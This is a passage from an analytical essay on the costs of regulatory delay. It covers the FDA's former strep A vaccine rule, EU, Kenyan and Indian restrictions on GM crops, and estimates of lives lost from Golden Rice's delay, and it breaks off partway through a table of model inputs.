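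According to the FDA, the rule never applied to properly tested experimental vaccines, and it stayed in force until June 2006. Scientific papers published long after that still described it as a broader ban. *An Experimental Group A Streptococcus Vaccine That Reduces Pharyngitis and Tonsillitis* describes a ban on vaccine research in human subjects that lasted two and a half decades. *Differing Efficacies of Lead Group A Streptococcal Vaccine Candidates* describes a ban on giving people strep A or any of its components, which ended in 2005. *A brief review on Group A Streptococcus pathogenesis and vaccine development* describes a ban on human vaccine development that ended in 2004.

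Some caution about M protein was reasonable even without a rule. In 1982 James Dale and Edwin Beachey reported that one of three rabbits injected with purified type 5 M protein had developed antibodies against heart tissue. They traced the problem to part of the M protein itself, which counted against the Chicago group's hope that impurities were to blame. By 1983 they and their colleagues had a possible solution, a synthetic fragment of the protein 20 amino acids long. It produced protective antibodies in animals and none against the heart, even at five times the dose. Anyone who avoided whole M protein in the 1980s may have been responding to such results and not to the FDA.

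### The workshop and the removal

On 29 and 30 March 2004 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the NIH, held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, to plan the further development of strep A vaccines. The agenda of NIAID's *Workshop on the Prevention of Group A Streptococcal Diseases and their Sequelae* (2004) listed four industry presentations, followed immediately by a session of more than an hour on the FDA's view. The FDA later named this workshop as one of the meetings where would-be developers had complained that the rule was an obstacle.

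Accounts that end the "ban" in 2004 are wrong, possibly because they date its end to the workshop, which had no power to change the rule. The FDA published its notice of removal on 2 December 2005, using a fast procedure for uncontroversial changes. Under that procedure, a rule takes effect on a set date unless someone submits a serious objection. The removal took effect on 2 June 2006, 26 months after the workshop and 27 years and five months after the rule began.

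The FDA said it was removing section 610.19 because the rule was obsolete, as the products it covered were no longer on the market, and because developers perceived it as an impediment. The agency did not say that strep A vaccines had turned out to be safe, and it did not need to, because it had other ways to protect trial participants. It pointed out that it already reviewed every experimental vaccine before anyone tested it on people, and could stop a trial that exposed them to unreasonable risk. Removing the section took away no protection from participants, since these powers did not depend on it.

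So the FDA could have cleared up the misunderstanding decades earlier with a short statement that the rule did not cover purified vaccines under study. That was as true in 1980 as in 2005, and no new experiment was needed to establish it. The NIH's recombinant DNA committee considered proposals for change every few months, but the FDA revisited the strep A rule only after people told it at meetings that the rule had discouraged them.

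### How much the rule explains

The strongest evidence that the rule held back research is the gap in human trials. According to *The Path to Group A Streptococcus Vaccines*, 25 years passed without a report of a strep A vaccine trial. Walkinshaw and colleagues believe that the rule's effects lingered after its removal and help to explain slow progress from 2006 to 2016. The FDA's statement is also good evidence, since agencies rarely volunteer that one of their rules has discouraged useful work.

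But trials resumed while the rule was still in force. In 2004 Karen Kotloff and colleagues published a phase 1 trial (the first and smallest stage of human testing) in JAMA. It tested a recombinant vaccine that combined M protein fragments from six strains. Asturias and colleagues list the FDA as the trial's regulator. The vaccine seemed safe in the small group of adults who received it, and Infection Control Today reported that it had not produced antibodies that cross-react with human tissue. Asturias's and Walkinshaw's reviews both place this trial after the rule's removal, which makes the removal look more decisive than it was. Amsen writes that Dale, whose vaccines use peptides designed in the laboratory, was able to "sidestep" the ban, but on the FDA's reading the rule did not apply to such vaccines.

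Some people in the field thought human trials were possible. The National Academies review, which Beachey and the rheumatic fever specialist Alan Bisno largely drafted, predicted that phase 1 trials of M protein fragments would begin shortly, and mentioned plans for larger trials, possibly in India and Chile. Its discussion of vaccine development attributed the slow progress to toxic reactions and to antibodies that attack the heart, and did not mention the FDA rule. Public funding also continued. NIAID reviewed its strep A programme in 1998 and cited that review a few years later when it invited applications for further research.

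Much of the gap must therefore have another cause, and one candidate is the near-disappearance of rheumatic fever from rich countries. The yearly rate among schoolchildren was 61 per 100,000 in Manhattan in the 1960s and under 2 in Memphis between 1977 and 1981. American parents, doctors and drug companies were losing interest in a vaccine at almost the same time as the FDA issued its rule, so it is very hard to tell whether a company that stayed away in 1985 was deterred by the regulation or by having so few paying customers.

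Strain diversity was the other big obstacle. Antibodies against one type of M protein often fail to protect against others, so a vaccine like the one Fox tested in 1973 would have had little effect on strep A as a whole. Amsen dates the discovery of this diversity to the early 1990s, but the National Academies review had already counted more than 70 types. Researchers now know of over 275. To cover many types, developers had to work out the structure of each protein, find safe fragments and join them. With more money and enthusiasm, they could have done some of this sooner, but the work would still have taken years.

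The Institute of Medicine's *Vaccines for the 21st Century* (2000) assumed that a strep A vaccine would need another 15 years and $400 million to be licensed. That period ended in 2015, and the rule was in force for only its first six years.

### The pipeline since 2006

The later history is a partial test of how much the rule mattered. If the rule had been the main obstacle, progress should have been much quicker once it was gone.

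The Canadian company ID Biomedical tested a vaccine against 26 strains in a phase 2 trial of 90 adults, 70 of whom received it. Infection Control Today reported that the vaccine produced antibodies to all 26 types and that the company linked no serious side effects to it. No manufacturer developed it further. Dale's team then built StreptAnova, which covers 30 strains, and finished a phase 1 trial in 2020. Of the 36 adults in the trial, 23 received the vaccine, and their antibodies rose against 24 of the 30 types. Dale had hoped this result would attract a large manufacturer, but he told Amsen that interest was no greater than before.

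Other developers have tried to get round strain diversity by using parts of the bacterium that vary little. *Phase I Trial of a Peptide-based Vaccine* (2025) describes a trial involving 30 adults in Alberta. It tested vaccines that combine a stable piece of M protein with a piece of another strep protein. A Brazilian candidate, StreptInCor, is in a trial that should run until 2028. Several groups have left out M protein, partly to avoid the risk to the heart. Moderna is working with academic teams on mRNA versions, which give the body instructions for making the antigens. Amsen reported in 2026 that no candidate had reached phase 3, the large trials that show whether a vaccine prevents disease.

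Lack of money is the most visible reason. The world loses about 17.4 million healthy life years annually to early death and disability from strep A, close to the 18.4 million lost to HIV/AIDS. Yet HIV/AIDS research receives about $1.5 billion a year, and strep A research about $14 million. At that rate, raising the $400 million that the Institute of Medicine thought necessary would take more than 28 years, longer than the rule lasted. Amsen took the burden and funding figures from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that funds vaccine research and has an interest in describing strep A as neglected. But the funding differs by a factor of about a hundred, so even a large error in the figures would still leave a wide gap.

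Manufacturers stay away because most people with rheumatic heart disease live outside the high-income countries, which have 16 percent of the world's people but provide 82 percent of its vaccine revenue. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, began work only in 2000. A strep A vaccine ready in 1995 would have had few buyers in rich countries and no such alliance to buy it for poor ones.

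The old safety concern also adds to the expense. In the five trials that Asturias and colleagues reviewed, researchers gave participants heart scans before and after vaccination, and in most of the trials they also tested for antibodies against human tissue. They found no sign of rheumatic fever. An editorial accompanying Kotloff's trial had predicted that such strict early studies would lengthen development. Massell's cases would have led cautious doctors to order these tests even without the FDA's rule, so the time and cost of the tests should not count against the rule.

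Strep A does not fit the definition of a false alarm, because the concern has not gone away entirely. The five trials vaccinated about 160 people, all adults, and found no cases. That result is compatible with a true risk of almost 2 percent, which would be disastrous in a vaccine for healthy children. Most specialists expect the risk of the newer designs to be far lower, because developers chose fragments that do not resemble human proteins. But only larger trials that include children can confirm this, and a chilling effect delays those trials.

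### What the delay cost

In the delay-cost formula, the starting point for the yearly benefit is the 17.4 million healthy life years that strep A costs the world. No vaccine would save them all. The National Academies' *Appendix 24*, part of the same 2000 report on vaccines, assumed that a strep A vaccine would be 75 percent effective and that 90 percent of infants would receive it. On those assumptions it would eventually save

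17.4 million × 0.75 × 0.9 = 11.7 million healthy life years a year.

This is probably generous, particularly for an early vaccine. Walkinshaw and colleagues report that the 30 types in StreptAnova match 48 percent of strains worldwide but only 28 percent in East Africa, although its developers expect it to protect against many related strains too. The one-half chance of success is a somewhat optimistic guess, since no strep A vaccine has yet passed a large trial. On these assumptions, the expected loss is about 5.9 million healthy life years for each year of delay.

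| Attributable delay | Expected loss (healthy life years) | Loss if a vaccine were certain to work and prevented the whole burden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0 | 0 |
| 3 years | 18 million | 52 million |
| 10 years | 59 million | 174 million |
| 27 years | 159 million | 470 million |

The last row, which simply multiplies the length of the "ban" by the burden of the disease, is not defensible. It assumes that work stopped in 1979, that no other obstacle mattered, and that a vaccine would otherwise have arrived 27 years sooner. But scientists spent much of that time learning how to make a vaccine that was safe and covered enough strains, and Kotloff's trial took place before the 27 years ended.

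The evidence supports a delay of about ten years at most. The National Academies review predicted human trials of M protein fragments in about 1986, but the first report of one came in 2004, 18 years later. Researchers spent some of those years combining fragments from several strains, and progress was also slow because rich countries no longer had much rheumatic fever. If the rule caused a little over half of the gap, and if each year lost at that stage also delays the finished vaccine by a year, then the rule has delayed the vaccine by about ten years.

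The second of those conditions is doubtful. Vaccines that passed early trials after 2006 have stalled for lack of funding for the next stage. Without the rule, developers might have reached the same point in the 1990s and then waited longer for funding, since Gavi did not yet exist and the World Health Assembly did not call for a strep A vaccine until 2018. In that case, the rule delayed early trials by years but a finished vaccine by little or nothing. Zero is therefore also a defensible value, even though the rule certainly discouraged people.

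Between these limits, a delay of one to five years seems most plausible. This range allows for harm to a small field that could not quickly replace the researchers and experience it lost, but biology and lack of money would still explain most of the wait for a vaccine. The middle value of three years gives a loss of about 18 million healthy life years, roughly the number lost to strep A worldwide in a single year.

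The rule's broad wording had almost no benefit to offset this loss. The rule kept crude mixtures off the market, but the FDA could have done the same by limiting the text to products with no standard of potency. Its ordinary review of experimental vaccines would still have protected the volunteers in any trial.

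## Restrictions on genetically modified crops, 1998 to 2026

Between October 1998 and May 2004 the European Union (EU) approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops, although no law required it to stop. GM crops carry DNA that breeders inserted in a laboratory. Most of those that farmers grow resist insects, tolerate herbicides, or both. Insect-resistant "Bt" crops make a protein from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that kills certain insects. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, so farmers can spray the whole field.

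### How Europe stopped without a ban

By 1998 the EU had approved 18 GM plants, including maize, rapeseed, chicory and soybeans, according to Enviweb, a Czech environmental news site. The last two approved were carnations. Applications then stalled in a committee of national officials, where approval required 62 of 87 votes, according to the trade newsletter BioWorld.

In June 1999 France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg turned the stalemate into a policy. Together they held 30 votes, which left the other ten members with 57, five short of approval. In a declaration reproduced in eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), the five countries asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, for full draft rules on labelling and traceability. They also called for risk assessment that took account of European ecosystems, and spoke of the need to "restore public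 and market confidence". Six more governments promised to be very cautious about new approvals. Germany's environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, called the result a de facto moratorium, "though legally-speaking we cannot call it that", according to India Environment Portal's *Moratorium on GMOS*.

He could not call it that because existing law required the EU to decide on each application. British officials made the same objection, and The Independent counted 11 pending applications.

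The five governments could not have kept up the halt alone, because the law let the Commission decide when ministers failed to agree. The Commission had used this power in January 1997 to approve a Bt maize against the wishes of most governments. But in 1999, The Independent reported, it put new applications on hold after research suggested that GM crops might endanger the monarch butterfly. Monarch caterpillars had died in a laboratory after eating leaves dusted with Bt maize pollen. Field studies published in 2001 found that caterpillars rarely encountered enough pollen to harm them, but the halt continued for more than two and a half years afterwards.

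The five governments also added to their conditions, and in late 2000 they were asking for rules on environmental liability, according to BioWorld. The EU agreed a new approval law that December, and the environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, had expected the halt to end by then. But she said that governments wanted to see further proposals before they would consider ending the halt, according to GMWatch's *EU says GMO "ban" to stay until at least mid-2001*.

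Two regulations passed in 2003 met the main demands. Food and feed had to carry a label if more than 0.9 percent of an ingredient was GM, even when refining had removed all the altered DNA, as in cooking oil. Each business in the supply chain had to tell the next one in writing that a product was GM, and keep the records for five years. The rules applied from April 2004, and in May the Commission approved imports of a Bt sweetcorn.

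Ministers had deadlocked over the sweetcorn too, so the Commission approved it using a power it had not used since 1998. The new laws therefore seem to have ended the halt by making the Commission willing to act, without persuading the governments that had blocked the votes. An experiment could not have ended the halt sooner, because those governments had asked for legislation, not a scientific result.

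### What the trade panel decided

The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). As part of its defence, the EU denied that any moratorium existed, but in September 2006 the WTO panel found that the EU had applied a general de facto moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003 (WTO, 2006). The period ends in August 2003 because that is when the WTO set up the panel.

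Trade rules require governments to complete their approval procedures without undue delay. The panel found undue delay for 24 of 27 products, according to *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System*, a statement from Global Farmer Network, which promotes biotech crops. The panel did not accept that the EU could wait for better legislation or for the science to develop. A government in doubt could refuse a crop or attach conditions, and revisit the decision later, but it could not leave the application unanswered.

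The panel also ruled against nine national bans on particular crops. Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had banned products that the EU had already approved, and none of the bans was based on a proper risk assessment.

The panel did not rule on whether GM crops are safe. According to Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, it also did not examine whether the EU may require approval before a GM product goes on sale, which the complainants had not disputed. The panel treated the general moratorium as a procedural delay, not a safety measure, so it did not assess whether the moratorium had a scientific basis. The ruling therefore does not support campaigners who cite it as proof that Europe's fears were groundless.

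The panel's ruling had little practical effect. According to Lieberman and Zito's *Contested Frames*, the panel imposed no sanctions and told the EU to follow its own procedures, and GM foods were still hard to find in European shops four years later.

### What changed on farms

Approvals since 2004 have mostly been for imports, especially of soybeans and maize for animal feed. The EU approved a GM potato for industrial starch in 2010, but its manufacturer, BASF, withdrew it two years later. European farmers grow only one GM crop commercially, a Bt maize called MON810, which the EU approved in 1998 before the halt. Plantings peaked in 2013 at about 150,000 hectares, nearly all in Spain, and covered roughly 1 percent of the EU's maize land.

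National bans explain part of this. Until 2015, a government that wanted to keep out an approved crop had to claim new evidence of danger, and the EU's scientific advisers repeatedly rejected such claims. A 2015 law removed that requirement. A government can now ask a company to exclude the country from its application, or can ban cultivation on grounds such as land use, farm policy, social and economic effects, or keeping GM material out of other crops. The ban may not contradict the EU's assessment of environmental risk.

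Seventeen of the EU's then 28 members opted out entirely within months, as did Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the Belgian region of Wallonia. *Maize tangled in policy debates on price, GMOs* (Leny, 2026) reports that countries opting out cited environmental and public health concerns. Still, governments no longer had to prove any danger to health, and most of the opt-outs have no expiry date. Outside the EU, Switzerland and Peru adopted moratoria with end dates but have renewed them.

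The bans are only part of the explanation. Supermarkets and food companies had begun removing GM ingredients in the late 1990s, so farmers could have had trouble selling GM crops even in countries without a ban.

### Separate rules for gene editing

The EU's main GM law dates from 2001, before breeders had tools such as CRISPR that change a plant's DNA at a chosen point. Breeders have long exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, and the law exempts the resulting plants. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with the newer, more precise methods were not exempt.

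According to the European Commission, governments asked for a study in November 2019 and received it in April 2021. The Commission proposed separate rules on 5 July 2023, and the EU adopted them on 17 June 2026. They came into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, ten years after the court's ruling. As of December 2026, gene-edited plants are still subject to the old GM rules. Before the new rules apply, the Commission must decide how officials will verify which plants qualify for lighter treatment. It collected comments on this until late September.

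The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers two methods. Targeted mutagenesis alters the plant's own DNA, and cisgenesis adds DNA from a plant it could have been crossed with. The regulation puts plants in category 1 if they have a limited set of changes that conventional breeding could have produced. According to the European Commission's *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, these plants are exempt from GM law once officials have verified that they qualify. Plants with more complex changes go into category 2 and still need a risk assessment and authorisation.

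Plants that tolerate herbicides or make insecticides cannot enter category 1, however small the genetic change. Parliament requested this exception, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. The exception makes sense only if the concern is how such crops affect farming, because an edit's precision does not depend on the trait it produces.

The reform leaves disputes about organic farming and patents unresolved and provides no route for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, 2024). The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) promises safeguards so that farmers can get patented plants at fair prices. The grain trade association Gafta reports that the provision for an expert group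 on patents took effect in July 2026, two years before the main rules.

### Kenya's ban and the courts

In September 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini's team at the University of Caen reported that rats fed a herbicide-tolerant maize, or the weedkiller used on it, developed more tumours and died earlier than controls. The experiment used 200 rats of a strain that often develops tumours with age, and only 20 were controls. With ten animals of each sex per group, chance could easily have produced the differences. The EU's food safety agency called the study inadequate in early October. The journal that published the study found no fraud but retracted it in November 2013 as inconclusive, and another journal republished it in 2014.

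Kenya's Cabinet banned imports of GM food and open cultivation of GM crops on 8 November 2012, a month after the European agency's criticism. Kenya already had a biosafety law and an authority to judge such products case by case. The ban was to last until the science on long-term health effects had been reviewed. A task force handed in its report in 2014, but the government never published it, according to Kenya Law's *Kenya Peasants League v Attorney General & 19 others* (2025). Nothing obliged the Cabinet to respond to the review, and the ban lasted eight more years, until a drought and a change of president led the government to lift it.

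Opponents went to court within days. Kenya Law (2023) covers the environment court's judgment on one of their petitions.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Cabinet lifts the ban |
| December 2022 | High Court extends a freeze on the decision until it has heard expert evidence |
| October 2023 | Environment and Land Court finds Kenya's biosafety rules adequate; the High Court's freeze continues |
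| November 2024 | High Court strikes out the remaining petitions as already decided; the freeze lapses |
| March 2025 | Court of Appeal forbids further steps towards imports or cultivation until it has heard an appeal |

The appeal judges reasoned that GM crops reproduce and crossbreed, so a later ruling against them might come too late to remove them. They did not find GM maize dangerous. Arrow and Fisher made the same argument for waiting about irreversible projects. It is reasonable for seed but much weaker for maize flour, which cannot pollinate anything, yet the order also covers imported food.

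The judges thought a further delay of "a couple of months" would be worthwhile. Fifteen months later, Kenya was still enforcing its ban on all genetically engineered imports, Gitonga (2026) found in *FAIRS Country Report Annual*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture. A separate High Court order in 2025 temporarily stopped the government from handling GM maize, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Temporarily Stops Govt From Handling, Transferring, or Using GMO Maize*.

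Drought has increased the harm from Kenya's ban on importing GM maize. In allAfrica's *Drought-Hit Kenya Should Lift Ban On GMO Maize Imports* (2026), the South African agricultural economist Wandile Sihlobo writes that Kenya may need to import two million tonnes of maize, half its yearly requirement. Kenyans eat white maize, which few countries export. South Africa harvested a record 17.4 million tonnes and uses 12 million, but most of its crop is GM. Sihlobo works for South African agribusiness, which would gain from the sales. Kenya can buy some maize elsewhere, so the harm from the ban is the higher price of that maize, plus whatever Kenyans go without.

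The ban on cultivation also keeps Kenyan farmers from using Bt maize to reduce insect damage. Scientists defending a Bt maize variety in court estimated that Kenya loses more than 400,000 tonnes of maize a year to stem borers, according to Milling MEA's *Kenyan scientists defend voluntary adoption of Bt maize*. That is about a tenth of the maize the country needs. Bt maize would save less than that, because many farmers would not plant it and it would not stop every insect.

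Kenyan officials have been more open to gene editing. In May 2026 the biosafety authority decided that bananas edited to resist a bacterial disease were not GM, because they contain no foreign DNA (CGIAR, *Kenya Clears Path for Field Trials of Gene-Edited Banana*, 2026).

### One aubergine, two countries

The caterpillar of the fruit and shoot borer tunnels into aubergines, where sprays can't easily reach it, so farmers in South Asia may spray dozens of times in a season. An Indian company, Mahyco, developed a Bt aubergine that kills the caterpillar. India's regulators cleared it in October 2009, but in February 2010 the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, halted its release until independent studies satisfied both the public and scientists. He set no deadline and did not say what results would be enough to lift the halt.

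Bangladesh approved the same technology in October 2013, and 20 farmers planted it the following year. In the 2017–18 season, researchers at the International Food Policy Research Institute ran a randomised trial with about 1,200 farmers. They assigned some villages to grow the Bt aubergine and others the same variety without the added gene. Yields were more than 40 percent higher in the Bt villages, and spending on pesticides was more than a third lower. Without random assignment, these differences might have arisen because better farmers chose the new seed.

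The trial lasted only one season and did not test whether the aubergine is safe to eat or how soon the caterpillars would become resistant, but it still weakens the case for India's halt. Waiting to learn more was reasonable in 2010, but after 2014 India could learn from its neighbour's fields at almost no cost. Once the results were in, further waiting deprived Indian farmers of the higher yields and would teach officials little unless they commissioned studies of safety and resistance.

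India has not decided on GM food crops. A panel of ministers has been reviewing them since February 2026, with a focus on field trials of GM mustard, according to *India a complex market for GM crops with Govt indecisive, say analysts* (2026). The New Indian Express' *India has never allowed import of GM products* (2026) reports that the commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, said in November that India would continue to bar GM imports.

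Bt cotton is legal in India, but cotton that also tolerates herbicide is not. Hindustan Times' *Why unapproved HTBt cotton production is spreading across India* (2026) describes the illegal crop's spread among farmers who want to spend less on weeding. Officials cannot properly monitor a crop planted in secret, so a widely ignored restriction may give less protection than a permit with conditions.

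### What Europe lost

The best-known estimates of Europe's losses come from Justus Wesseler, an economist at Wageningen University who also estimated India's losses from not adopting Golden Rice. In *Ban on gmos has a high price*, a 2015 interview in the university's magazine, Resource, he put the cost of not accepting MON810 maize at more than €130 million a year and the cost of refusing GM sugar beet at €100 million to €160 million, based on calculations he made in 2007 and 2004. He said he took no money from industry, though the EU had paid for some of his research on GM crops.

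Together the two figures come to roughly €230 million to €290 million a year, or about 50 cents for each person in the EU. The loss is small, and as Wesseler said, no Europeans died because of it. The total leaves out crops that companies never developed because they expected no European market, and nobody can count those with much confidence.

The 1998 halt did not cause all of even this modest loss. MON810 was legal throughout, so the maize losses came from national bans and from farmers and buyers who did not want it. The halt did block approval of GM sugar beet, but sugar companies worried about their customers might have refused the crop anyway. One reader of the interview objected that nobody can calculate the price without knowing the long-term costs of GM crops. The objection is a fair warning about the net figure, but it does not justify treating the loss as zero.

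### Objections that a safety finding cannot settle

Leny reports that major scientific and regulatory bodies generally consider authorised GM foods safe to eat. If every opponent accepted this, the health dispute would end, but several other objections would remain.

Some people do not want to eat GM food, for ethical or religious reasons or because they distrust the companies that sell it. They do not have to show that it is harmful, any more than a vegetarian has to show that meat is. Their objection supports labels rather than a ban, because a ban also takes the choice away from people who would buy the food. The objection is stronger against the EU's new rules, which exempt category 1 food from GM labelling. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) reports that critics accuse lawmakers of abolishing minimum rights for consumers, breeders and food companies.

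Some objections to GM crops concern who owns the seed, which feeding studies don't address. Ann Maina of the Biodiversity and Biosafety Association of Kenya describes the fight as one "against corporate control over our livelihoods and food systems". Farmers who plant patented seed may lose the right to save it for the next year, and patented genes can drift into a neighbour's field. But a ban on GM crops is a poor remedy, since large companies already have great influence in Kenya through hybrid seeds and farm chemicals. A Kenyan court dealt with part of the problem more directly in November 2025, when it struck down rules that stopped farmers from saving and sharing indigenous seeds. Chauhan, in *Farmer groups warn MPs that Seeds Bill and trade deals could weaken*, describes similar fears in India about a seeds bill and trade talks, neither of which is specific to GM crops. Farmers can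 also save some GM seed, such as the Bt aubergine varieties that a public institute bred in Bangladesh.

Whether insects will become resistant to a Bt crop is an empirical question, but a safety test before approval can't answer it, because the answer depends on how farmers use the crop. Suppose one in 1,000 copies of a gene in an insect population gives resistance to Bt, and an insect needs two resistant copies to survive. Only about one insect in a million will have two. If every field is planted with Bt crops, these survivors will mate with each other and all their offspring will be resistant. If farmers plant a non-Bt crop nearby as a refuge, the survivors will nearly always mate with the many ordinary insects from the refuge, and their offspring, with one resistant copy each, will die on the Bt plants.

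Few Indian cotton growers planted refuges of non-Bt cotton, and the pink bollworm, a cotton pest, overcame both Bt proteins in their crop within about 15 years. American growers did plant refuges, later combined Bt cotton with releases of sterile moths, and had eradicated the pest from their cotton by 2018. Weeds also develop resistance, and American farmers who relied on one weedkiller year after year now have weeds that survive it. Conditions on use and continued monitoring suit the problem of resistance better than a permanent ban or an unconditional approval.

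The broadest objection is to the kind of farming that GM crops encourage. Critics in Kenya argue that yields are low because soils are poor and farmers can't afford fertiliser, and that GM maize would distract from fixing these problems. They may be right about the main cause, but a farmer can use better seed and more fertiliser together. The objection about cross-pollination is stronger. Even if stray GM pollen were found to harm nobody's health, an organic farmer whose maize picked it up could still lose the premium price. Separating fields and compensating farmers can reduce that conflict, but someone still has to decide how much inconvenience each kind of farmer should bear for the other.

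## Golden Rice, 2000 to 2026: what the delay cost

Golden Rice is a GM rice whose grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Scientists announced it in 2000 as a remedy for vitamin A deficiency, but as of December 2026 no country grows it commercially. Europe lost only modest sums of money by refusing GM crops, whereas estimates of the losses from Golden Rice's delay are in children's lives. These estimates depend heavily on how much of the delay opponents and regulators caused.

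### How the rice makes beta-carotene

Vitamin A deficiency damages the eyes and weakens the immune system, so children die of infections such as measles that they might otherwise have survived. It is most common where families eat little besides a starchy staple. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) reports that the deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. These widely repeated figures date from the 1990s, and the problem has shrunk considerably since.

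Rice plants make beta-carotene in their leaves, but the process shuts down in the grain. To restart it, developers used genes from daffodils, maize and bacteria, according to Ara's *Rice with fish and vegetables* (2025). The daffodil gene makes an enzyme that joins two molecules already in the grain into a colourless compound, phytoene. The bacterial gene makes an enzyme that turns phytoene into lycopene, the red pigment in tomatoes. The rice's own enzymes then convert lycopene into beta-carotene.

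The 1999 prototype contained about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram of rice. In 2005 researchers at the seed company Syngenta replaced the daffodil gene with one from maize, and their best grains contained more than 20 times as much. The developers license the rice free to farmers who earn less than $10,000 a year.

### From field trials to a court order

Breeders at the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines then had to cross the new trait into varieties that Asian farmers already grew. In August 2013 protesters uprooted one of their trial plots, which covered about 1,000 square metres in Camarines Sur province.

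IRRI's local partner, the government's Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), applied on 28 February 2017 to run further field trials and to have the rice approved as food, according to the Philippine Court of Appeals (2024). The farmers' network MASIPAG and Greenpeace objected within weeks. Philippine regulators permitted the trials in May 2019 and approved the rice as food that December. Food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already cleared it. In July 2021 PhilRice received the world's first permit for commercial planting, and farmers harvested almost 70 tons in 2022.

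MASIPAG, Greenpeace and others petitioned the Supreme Court in October 2022, which referred the case to the Court of Appeals. On 17 April 2024 the appeal judges revoked the planting permit, without finding that Golden Rice had harmed anyone. They cited conflicting scientific views and found that regulators were not independently monitoring the crop. They also objected that planting permits no longer had an expiry date. Finally, a local safety committee had lacked an elected official when PhilRice applied for its field trials. PhilRice added one in 2019, but only after receiving the trial permit, so the judges ruled both that permit and the planting permit that depended on it invalid.

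The order lasts until the agencies submit "proof of safety and compliance with all legal requirements". This is a very weak evidence standard because it does not say what would count as proof. The judges also stopped all new applications for GM organisms, even for work in closed laboratories, until the government showed how it would monitor them. That wider freeze evidently did not last, since regulators approved another GM rice, enriched with iron and zinc, in April 2026 (ISAAA, *The Future of Food and Law II*, 2026). MASIPAG has objected to that rice too (Davao Today, *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*, 2026).

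The Court of Appeals modified the ruling in August 2024 but did not lift the ban on growing Golden Rice, and PhilRice has asked the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling. The ban was still in force in December 2025, and government projects to support the crop had stopped, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). The case was still pending in mid-2026, and no ruling had been reported by December. Bangladesh has left an application undecided since 2017, according to Olvera's *Golden Rice Delay Dashboard* (2026).

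### What the $199 million means

Wesseler and David Zilberman, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked why India had not adopted Golden Rice when its benefits seemed so much greater than its costs. They reasoned that the government must see some further cost, such as political trouble or a risk to the environment. They called this the perceived cost and calculated how large it would have to be to explain the delay.

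The benefit estimate comes from the pessimistic scenario of an earlier Indian study. At $500 for each healthy life year saved, a launch in 2002 would have been worth $2,784 million over all future years, discounted at 3 percent a year. Publicity and extra breeding would have cost $20 million, leaving a net benefit of $2,764 million.

The government could also wait. In the model, it expects to wait ten years on average to learn whether its fears are justified, and it gives them an even chance of proving groundless. If they do, it launches the rice then, and otherwise it never does. Postponing is therefore worth

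2,764 × 0.5 × 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.02955) = $1,067 million,

where 0.5 is the chance that the fears are groundless, 0.1 is the yearly rate at which the answer arrives, and 0.02955 is the discount rate in continuous form.

Launching immediately is worth $2,764 million minus the perceived cost. Waiting is the better choice only if the perceived cost is more than

2,764 − 1,067 = $1,697 million.

Spread over ten years at 3 percent interest, this comes to $199 million a year.

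The $199 million a year is the smallest perceived cost that would make the delay rational, though people often quote it as money that India lost. It depends on the probability that Wesseler and Zilberman assigned to the fears being groundless. At 70 percent, the threshold would fall to about $149 million a year, and at 30 percent it would rise to about $249 million, though the rice would be equally useful in each case. In the model, the loss from ten years' delay is $707 million in total. On the same yearly basis as the $199 million, that is about $83 million, less than half the figure people quote.

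### Where the 1.4 million life years come from

The figure for lost life years comes from a separate calculation, which compares a launch in 2002 with one in 2012. In the model, the 2002 launch would save 5.57 million healthy life years over all future years, discounted to 2002, and the 2012 launch would save 4.14 million. The difference, 1.42 million, is the loss from delaying the whole adoption curve by ten years. It includes years of disability as well as early deaths, and some of it falls after 2012 because a later launch also delays full adoption.

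*Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems*, a blog post on Scientific American's website, cited this result and said, "These are real deaths, real disability, real suffering." Vitamin A deficiency does cause all three, but these particular losses were estimated, not counted, using a model based on the assumption that India could have launched the rice in 2002.

That assumption is the model's main weakness. In 2002 only the prototype existed, and it contained very little beta-carotene. Wesseler and Zilberman chose a low estimate of the benefits, which partly makes up for this, but they still attributed all ten years of delay to the government's fears. If a good variety would not have been ready until 2007, those fears could account for only five years of delay by 2012, and the loss falls to about 660,000 life years. The perceived cost has the same problem. If breeders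 had no variety suitable for Indian farmers, that alone would explain why India did not approve Golden Rice.

### Olvera's 106,000 deaths

Abi Olvera, research director at the Golden Gate Institute for AI, published a larger estimate in 2026. She attributed about 106,000 child deaths (range 71,000 to 141,000) between 2006 and 2024 to the campaign against Golden Rice. The estimate covers eleven countries, and India accounts for about three-quarters of the deaths. Reason reported it in *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice* (2026) and called the calculations conservative.

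Olvera published her full script, so anyone can check it. These are the main inputs.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Deaths of children under five | Yearly figures for each country; in India, 2.3 million in 2000 and 560,000 in 2024 |
| Share of children deficient | 21 to 57 percent at the start, falling 1.5 to 4 percent a year |
| Risk of death if deficient | 1.75 times that of other children |
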